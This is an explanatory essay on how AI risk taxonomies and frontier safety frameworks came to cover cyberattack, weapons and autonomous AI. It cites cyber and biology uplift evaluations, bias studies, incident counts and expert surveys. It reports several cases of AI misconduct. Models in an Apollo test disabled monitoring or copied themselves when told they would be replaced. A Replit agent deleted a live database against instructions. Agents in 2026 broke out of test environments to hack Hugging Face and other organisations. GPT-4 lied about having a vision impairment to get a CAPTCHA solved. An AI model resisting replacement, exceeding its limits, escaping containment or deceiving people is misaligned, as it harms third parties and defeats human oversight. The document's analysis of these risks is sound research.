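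GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

Twelve successes in a row make it unlikely that the model's true success rate on Zero Energy's network is much below 78%. At that rate, the chance of twelve straight successes is only about 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But all twelve runs targeted this one network, which nobody was defending, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might have staff who notice an intruder, though many of the schools and small agencies that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about do not.

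A second tester, the security company Irregular, found a large but less complete improvement. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it gave models real software and hardware to attack, at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. In a separate set of tests that require a model to plan a whole attack and recover from its mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

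OpenAI calls its threshold for the most dangerous level of ability "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, and AISI considers its own result consistent with the rating. OpenAI's researchers had forecast in 2021 that capable models would find flaws that basic scanning tools miss, and this came true within about five years.

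### What attackers did with the tools

Greater ability does not automatically lead to more attacks. On 3 November 2026 officials could see software companies fixing hundreds of flaws at a time but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September.

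*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) details the agency's warning about software that lets a model run an attack by itself. Security professionals built these programs for authorised tests. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers reportedly used one program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

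The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that these attackers exploit. It thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and the attacks are noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. They differ from earlier attacks in speed, persistence and cost. Attackers can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. This is close to the mechanism that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018, in which software replaces scarce skilled labour.

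The evidence is less clear on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automated searches for flaws to favour defenders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave this view some support when he said AI was helping developers find and fix flaws faster than ever. The project that maintains the widely used Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But a flaw remains exploitable on every computer whose owner has not installed the fix. David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency told organisations after the Zero Energy result to reassess their resilience now.

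### Help with biological and other weapons

The best way to measure uplift is to give two groups the same task, one with a language model and the other with only the internet. Nobody had published such a trial on weapons when the early lists appeared. Testing has since become routine, and AISI alone has studied more than 30 leading systems in fields including chemistry and biology.

How much a language model helps depends heavily on whether the task is done on paper or in a laboratory. In a small trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic published in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets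 of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a suitable comparison.

In a laboratory trial, by contrast, novices with language models did not complete a core sequence of practical tasks related to handling viruses at a higher rate than those without. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models. Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference far from statistically significant.

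This null result is informative but not decisive. The two percentages represent about four people who finished in one group and five in the other, and a trial in which almost everyone fails has little power to detect a moderate benefit. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled these tasks, they estimated a success rate 1.4 times as high with a model, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which later models have far surpassed.

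Together, the trials suggest that models help people most with reading and planning. Manual skill was still an obstacle in 2025. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that controls on materials and equipment matter more than access to information, though a good plan might help a group that already includes someone with laboratory training.

Developers' safeguards are a separate kind of evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions show that the companies had become less certain that their models were harmless, but not that any model could give such help, let alone that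 anyone had tried to use one for it.

However, attackers had consulted chatbots about ordinary explosives. In January 2025 the police in Las Vegas reported that a man who blew up a truck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while preparing. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warnings. He might have managed as well with a search engine, so the case does not prove that ChatGPT made him more capable. It still matches the brief warning about weapons that Kenton and colleagues gave in 2021.

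### Agents that left their test environments

Autonomy risk is the hardest of the three to put a date on, because it depends on what people had told a system to do. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that several models, given a goal and documents suggesting that their operators would replace them, sometimes tried to switch off monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere. The documents and computers were part of the test, so nobody was at risk. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. Nobody had directed the deletion, and it harmed a real business, though only the customer who had chosen to use the agent was affected.

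The incidents of 2026 affected parties other than the AI developers. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in May thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of environments meant to keep them off the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they got in through a flaw previously unknown to the platform. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

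The July incident happened during tests of hacking ability. People had asked the models to attack something, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The definition of autonomy risk used here does not require a machine to have its own ambitions, so it includes an agent that pursues an assigned goal too far. The harm came from an action outside the limits that people had set, and the barriers meant to enforce those limits failed.

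These events also show that the risks from cyberattack and autonomous AI overlap. An agent without hacking skills could not have got out, so the progress that made cyberattack a serious risk also made autonomy risk more serious. In 2021 Kenton and colleagues had imagined a system that got out by persuading its guard, whereas the agents of 2026 had tools and got out through faulty software. The DeepMind taxonomy considered language models only as sources of text, so it could describe the first route but not the second.

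The reports describe break-ins, not deaths or enormous losses. The break-ins matter mainly as evidence that controls can fail at companies with more reason and money than most to get them right. The public knows about them largely because the companies disclosed them, so the number of known cases may depend as much on companies' willingness to report as on how often agents escape.

The European Commission has treated the incidents as a test of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked for more, including on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month, though the decision might slip to January. Fines can reach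 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

Whether the law applies is disputed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law would apply to a model once a company sells it but not while the company is testing how dangerous it is, and the harm in July 2026 came before any customer was involved. The DeepMind taxonomy drew a similar boundary by covering the operation of language models and leaving out harms from producing them.

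### Bias and misinformation by the same standard

The main harms in the early lists remain, but the evidence for them has changed in ways that nobody could have predicted from GPT-3's results.

Bias has become harder to see. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models statements with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race. In hypothetical trials for an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had taught models to avoid openly racist statements but had not removed this difference.

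Bias can also change direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several leading models to choose candidates for job interviews. Simple instructions to be fair worked in artificial tests. But when the researchers added realistic detail, such as a description of the company and a demand to be selective, interview rates for different groups differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A taxonomy that listed only GPT-3's stereotypes would have led a tester to look for the opposite pattern, which supports Bender and colleagues' warning that an audit finds only what its designers think to check.

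Both studies are experiments that easily meet the looser standard of evidence in a language model, but neither identifies a person who was denied a job or sent to prison because of a biased language model. Such people may well exist, because someone rejected by a model seldom learns why. If critics of the early lists must identify victims before calling cyberattack observed, defenders must do the same for bias, which is difficult for language models in particular.

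Misinformation meets the stricter standard more easily. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's false account of the airline's fares. The sums were small, but in both cases the victims are identifiable and the cause is clear.

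The errors were also still common in 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers from four popular assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The broadcasters were not neutral, because they were partly judging how assistants used their own journalism, and the study tested the free versions of mid-2025. Even so, significant problems in nearly half the answers from products with hundreds of millions of users justify the space that the DeepMind taxonomy gave to false information.

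### What incident counts measure

Individual cases cannot show which harms are most common. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues compared the risks that developers mention in model cards (the short documents that accompany a published model) with 967 risks from 43 research frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from all kinds of AI. They sorted all three sets using the categories of *The AI risk repository*, an extended version of the DeepMind taxonomy.

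| Category | Model cards | Research | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Discrimination and toxic content made up 27% of the incidents, more than any other category, and over 44% of the mentions in model cards. Another 24% of incidents were failures of the system itself, mostly because it could not do its job reliably. The early lists were right to put discrimination first if harms are ranked by frequency.

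Their clearest mistake, on these figures, concerned fraud. Weidinger and colleagues cut most of their entry on it in 2022, but scams, fraud and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all incidents. Disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns account for another 7%. Together, these two kinds make up almost all malicious use, which leaves at most one or two percent of incidents for the third kind, which covers cyberattack and weapons. AI systems that pursue their own goals account for less than 1%, or no more than eight incidents.

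The incident data are too limited to show that the early lists gave cyberattack and autonomy about the right amount of space. The data end in January 2025, before the espionage campaign and all of the break-ins by agents. Volunteers compile the database from news reports, so it will probably include an insulting chatbot but will miss an intelligence service that uses a model successfully. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage may distort the record.

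More importantly, the database counts every incident once, regardless of severity. One entry is an image search for chief executives in which the first woman to appear, after eleven rows of men, was a Barbie doll. Another is a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. An attack that shut down a power grid would also be one entry. Each category's share of the total therefore measures how often journalists report that kind of harm, and it would barely change if a rare kind became much more severe. Measuring severity would require recording the deaths, injuries and losses in each case, and even that would miss disasters that have not happened yet.

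The model cards are weak evidence for a different reason, because only 14% of the 461,181 cards had a section on risk and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Rao and colleagues included the copies when they compared the three collections, so a warning about bias in one popular model could count thousands of times. After they removed duplicates, they found that the share of misuse had risen fourfold between 2022 and 2024, but only to 4%. At the time of the early taxonomies, developers were therefore giving misuse even less space than it had in the taxonomies.

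### What expert estimates add

Counts of past incidents cannot show how severe rare events would be, so researchers also ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The specialists named their three greatest worries and, for each risk, divided 100 points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a comparable scale. The estimates cover the five years to 2030 and assume that organisations and governments carry on as before.

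| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattack | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, if the chance is the same every year. In the earlier invented example, a rare danger deserved priority over a guaranteed loss once its yearly chance exceeded 0.1%. On these estimates, weapons and cyberattack would rank near the top of any list ordered by expected harm.

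The table also shows how much the ranking of risks depends on the measure. False information has almost the same average severity as weapons and cyberattack. Only the estimates of catastrophe separate them, and even those have overlapping intervals. When asked for their main worries, the same experts ranked overreliance on AI eighth out of 24 risks, but their severity ratings put it twentieth. They gave every one of the 24 risks, including discrimination, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

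Those numbers may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and each rated only the risks in their own field, which people tend to take more seriously. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The figures are not directly comparable, because in one of those tournaments an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe.

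The definition of catastrophe is another problem. During a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. The study also put cyberattack and every kind of weapon in one category, so we can't tell from its 21% which of them the experts feared. One expert who gave that category a high probability may have been thinking of a very expensive year of online crime, and another of an engineered pandemic.

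## How later lists brought these risks in

The category that combines cyberattack with every kind of weapon comes from *The AI risk repository*, which developed it from the DeepMind entry on malicious code. The repository's researchers, at MIT and elsewhere, tried to sort risks that others had listed into the 2022 version of the DeepMind taxonomy, and changed the taxonomy wherever a risk did not fit. Their record of the changes helps show whether the early lists needed only a few more entries or a different method.

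### Stretching the DeepMind taxonomy

The researchers chose the taxonomy because it was among the most cited they had found, had unusually broad categories and had already gone through several versions. They revised it in three rounds.

1. One researcher sorted 100 risks using the taxonomy's own definitions. Most of the leftovers concerned faults in AI systems themselves or attacks on those systems. The team added a seventh area for them, with headings for AI that pursues its own goals, unreliable systems, systems nobody can interpret, AI sentience and lethal autonomous weapons. It also widened the entry on code for cyber security threats to "Use of AI for cyberattacks, weapon development, or mass harm", and added headings for competition between developers and failures of governance.
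2. The same researcher sorted another 100 risks. The team reworded headings so that they would apply to more than language models, and dropped the separate heading for autonomous weapons. The final definition of the cyberattack category names these weapons alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.
3. The researcher sorted the remaining 577 risks. The heading on AI that pursues its own goals turned out to mix what a system does with what it is able to do, so the team split off a new one, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

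The current version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, including one for risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

Cyberattack and weapons were easy to add because the taxonomy already had an area for malicious uses, and its heading only needed to be broadened. Autonomy risk required a new area, because none of the original six obviously covered a system that acts against its users' wishes.

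Dangerous capabilities were the hardest to fit, because a capability is a property of a model, while the other headings describe harms or how they come about. A model that can break into a power company has that capability even if nobody ever uses it. The new heading therefore overlaps with the old ones, and the researchers had to choose the better fit for each risk. Skill at hacking, for example, could go under malicious use or dangerous capabilities. Going by the source documents, the researchers classed people as the cause of 76% of the risks in the cyberattack and weapons category, and AI systems as the cause of 90% of those under dangerous capabilities.

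### How many lists now cover them

The latest text of the repository, from March 2026, covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. A new version in December 2025 added about 200 of those risks and nine of the documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
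| Cyberattack, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |

Cyberattack and weapons now appear in nearly as many lists as discrimination. But a document counts as covering a subject if it has even one entry on it. Both versions of the DeepMind taxonomy count towards the 60%, although the entry in the 2022 version is shorter. The combined category also doesn't show how many documents discuss biological weapons and how many mention only malware.

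The researchers left out lists that covered only one kind of risk, so specialist work on pathogens or computer security would not appear. One person coded each risk, and nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

Published taxonomies that cover cyberattack or weapons have not generally dropped the older concern of unfair discrimination. In the repository's document-by-document results, 27 of the 43 documents that cover cyberattack or weapons also cover unfair discrimination. That is 63%, the same share as in the whole collection.

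### The headings of the GPT-4 system card

The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, had already covered both kinds of risk. It has twelve headings.

| Heading in the system card | Nearest place in the 2021 DeepMind taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Misinformation harms |
| Harmful content | Toxic language |
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Stereotypes; lower performance for some groups |
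| Disinformation and influence operations | Disinformation |
| Conventional and unconventional weapons | A clause on autonomous weapons |
| Privacy | Leaking or inferring private information |
| Cybersecurity | Part of the entry on malicious code |
| Risky emergent behaviours | Deferred to other literature |
| Interactions with other systems | None |
| Economic impacts | Inequality and worse jobs; creative economies |
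| Acceleration of AI development | None |
| Overreliance | Overreliance |

Seven of the twelve headings cover subjects from the DeepMind taxonomy, and one of these seven uses the same three terms as Shelby and colleagues. Weapons and cybersecurity, which previously shared an entry, now have separate headings, while environmental harm has none.

OpenAI also changed how it gathered evidence. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 outside experts to test the model. Their fields included fairness, law, chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. DeepMind's researchers had listed none of the last four among their sources.

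For the weapons section, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training. Its longer answers were often vague or wrong, however, and a weapon also requires materials and equipment that are hard to obtain, so the testers did not end up with a usable plan. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), the section runs to three pages, far more than the DeepMind entry.

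In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could also draft convincing emails to a company's employees if the tester gave it background on them.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested for autonomy risk by checking whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found that they could not. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

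This fits the definition of deception that Kenton and colleagues had proposed two years earlier, and it resembles, on a small scale, the example of the guard who is talked into helping. But the researchers had set the task and prompted the model to reason aloud, so the exercise is better evidence of GPT-4's capabilities than of its tendencies.

OpenAI wrote that its categories overlap and were not meant as an ideal taxonomy, and acknowledged that any such list favours some perspectives. It also thought its choice of testers had probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. The card shows that a developer could add headings to the existing list without abandoning it, though bringing in specialists who could test the new entries was the larger change.

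### Starting from what a model can do

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed starting with what a model can do. It considered only harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society. Will Hawkins and Iason Gabriel, who had worked on the DeepMind taxonomy, co-wrote it.

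"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, developing AI, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. Self-proliferation includes breaking out of its computing environment, earning money and running copies of itself. The MIT AI Risk Repository's definition of dangerous capabilities includes all of these except long-term planning.

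The method is to test whether a model can cause extreme harm, and then whether it is inclined to. Tests of inclination check for behaviour such as the model resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it acted against its makers' intentions. Before releasing such a model, developers would need strong evidence that neither will happen.

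This approach lets developers act before anyone is hurt. They can test smaller models to predict what a larger one will be able to do, repeat the tests during training, and delay or stop training if the results are alarming. The DeepMind labels had no such step between "anticipated" and "observed".

Shevlane and colleagues include these risks but keep a narrow scope. They exclude harms that depend heavily on social, political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal little about them. They also exclude harms from models that do important work badly. They note that researchers already had tests for racial and gender bias, truthfulness and toxicity, and describe their proposal as an extension of those tests. They leave most social harms to existing work, much as the DeepMind taxonomy had left distant dangers to other literature.

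### Starting from where people use it

Weidinger was first author of the other proposal, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Its premise is that an AI system needs both people and machines to work as intended, so testing the machine alone is not enough. It divides evaluation into three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how widespread use affects society, the economy and the environment.

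*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label data for AI, summarises the reasoning. Capability tests give early indications of harm but are not sufficient evidence of it, because context determines whether a capability hurts anyone. Some effects, such as political polarisation or a loss of trust in the media, appear only at scale.

For help with biological weapons, the first layer, a capability test, checks whether a model answers questions about viruses correctly. The second layer requires a trial with people, such as the one that gave novices real laboratory tasks. The third would examine how many people might try to make such weapons and how well suppliers control dangerous materials. A developer who tested only capability could overestimate the danger. Evidence from the third layer might come too late.

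The layers work less well for autonomous AI. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved no public release and no ordinary user whose behaviour a researcher could have studied. Testing what the models could do and how well their barriers held was much more relevant.

In the paper on sociotechnical evaluation, Weidinger and her new co-authors extended the earlier DeepMind taxonomy and proposed a method for testing its entries. The repository's researchers found 13 of their 24 subdomains in each version of that taxonomy and 15 in the new paper. One of the two additions was AI that pursues its own goals.

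### Later sociotechnical lists

Other writers in the sociotechnical tradition chose differently. By the repository's coding, Solaiman and colleagues' 2023 guide to evaluating the social impact of generative AI covers discrimination, privacy, labour and the environment, but not cyberattack, weapons or AI that pursues its own goals. Abercrombie and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy of AI harms covers cyberattack or weapons, but not AI that pursues its own goals.

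Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024) objected to the growing attention to catastrophe and deliberately gave it less prominence. In *Mapping the Individual, Social, and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models*, they argued that international discussions of AI already overemphasised technical safety and existential risk. As a corrective, they offered 14 categories of risk and harm, arranged by their effects on individuals, society and the living world.

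*LLM Harms: A Taxonomy and Discussion* (2025) groups harms by stage of a product's life, from the work before a model exists to the applications that others build on it. Deliberate attacks clearly belong in its separate category for misuse and malicious application. Autonomy risk fits less easily, because the taxonomy separates a model's direct output from what people do with it.

### What regulators and companies now list

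The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes all three risks. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to consider further risks, including those to non-discrimination, privacy and the environment, but the code does not require the same fixed assessment of each. Its first draft, in November 2024, had listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks.

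Signatories must also supply a safety framework, a company policy for identifying and limiting severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Nine of the twelve monitor two to four areas of risk, typically from the four that the EU code specifies.

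| List | Cyberattack | Weapons | Autonomous AI | Discrimination, privacy and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stochastic Parrots" (2021) | Absent | Absent | Absent | All three |
| Stanford report (2021) | Brief mention | Military systems that fire by mistake | Part of a section | All three |
| DeepMind taxonomy (2021) | Part of one entry | Clause on autonomous weapons | Deferred | All three |
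| DeepMind taxonomy (2022) | Shorter entry | Dropped from the entry | Deferred | All three |
| Shelby and colleagues (2022) | Absent | A phrase | Absent | All three |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading | No heading for environment |
| Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Listed capability | Listed capability | Several listed capabilities | None |
| *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) | Under malicious use | Under malicious use | One risk | All three |
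| *The AI risk repository* (2026) | Category shared with weapons | Category shared with cyberattack | Own category, and part of another | All three |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Required | CBRN required | Required | For consideration |
| Company frameworks in Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Usual area | CBRN a usual area | Common area | Not among the usual areas |

The priorities in the last rows are nearly the reverse of those in the first. The early lists most consistently included discrimination, privacy and environmental harm, which are now secondary or missing in the documents that set limits on the most capable models.

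These risks are omitted partly because other rules and documents cover them. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and the EU code's transparency chapter has developers record the energy they use in training. Companies may also report on bias and privacy elsewhere, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks. But a system card records what testers found, while a framework is meant to set out when a company will add protections or hold a model back. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so that enforceable commitment doesn't cover risks the framework omits.

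Few companies explain how they chose which risks to include. OpenAI and Meta do give criteria, among them that a risk should be severe, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination would not easily meet the last two, because it is much older than AI and courts can sometimes remedy it. But Stelling and colleagues note that neither company explains why the categories it left out fail the criteria.

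Cohere, a Canadian developer, says it excludes autonomy, radiological and nuclear risks because research on how likely they are is too immature and accounts of how the harm would happen are unclear. The DeepMind taxonomy gave anticipated risks less space for similar reasons.

The frameworks are also weak on the risks they do cover. An assessment by the non-profit SaferAI gave them overall scores of 8% to 34%, using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These are demanding standards for a young field, and the scores measure written commitments, not what companies do in practice. SaferAI had also helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. Still, no company published severity and probability scores for its risk scenarios, although OpenAI researchers had graded hazards that way in 2022.

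All twelve scored 10% or less on having a process for finding kinds of risk not already on their lists. DeepMind's researchers had at least begun with workshops for that purpose.
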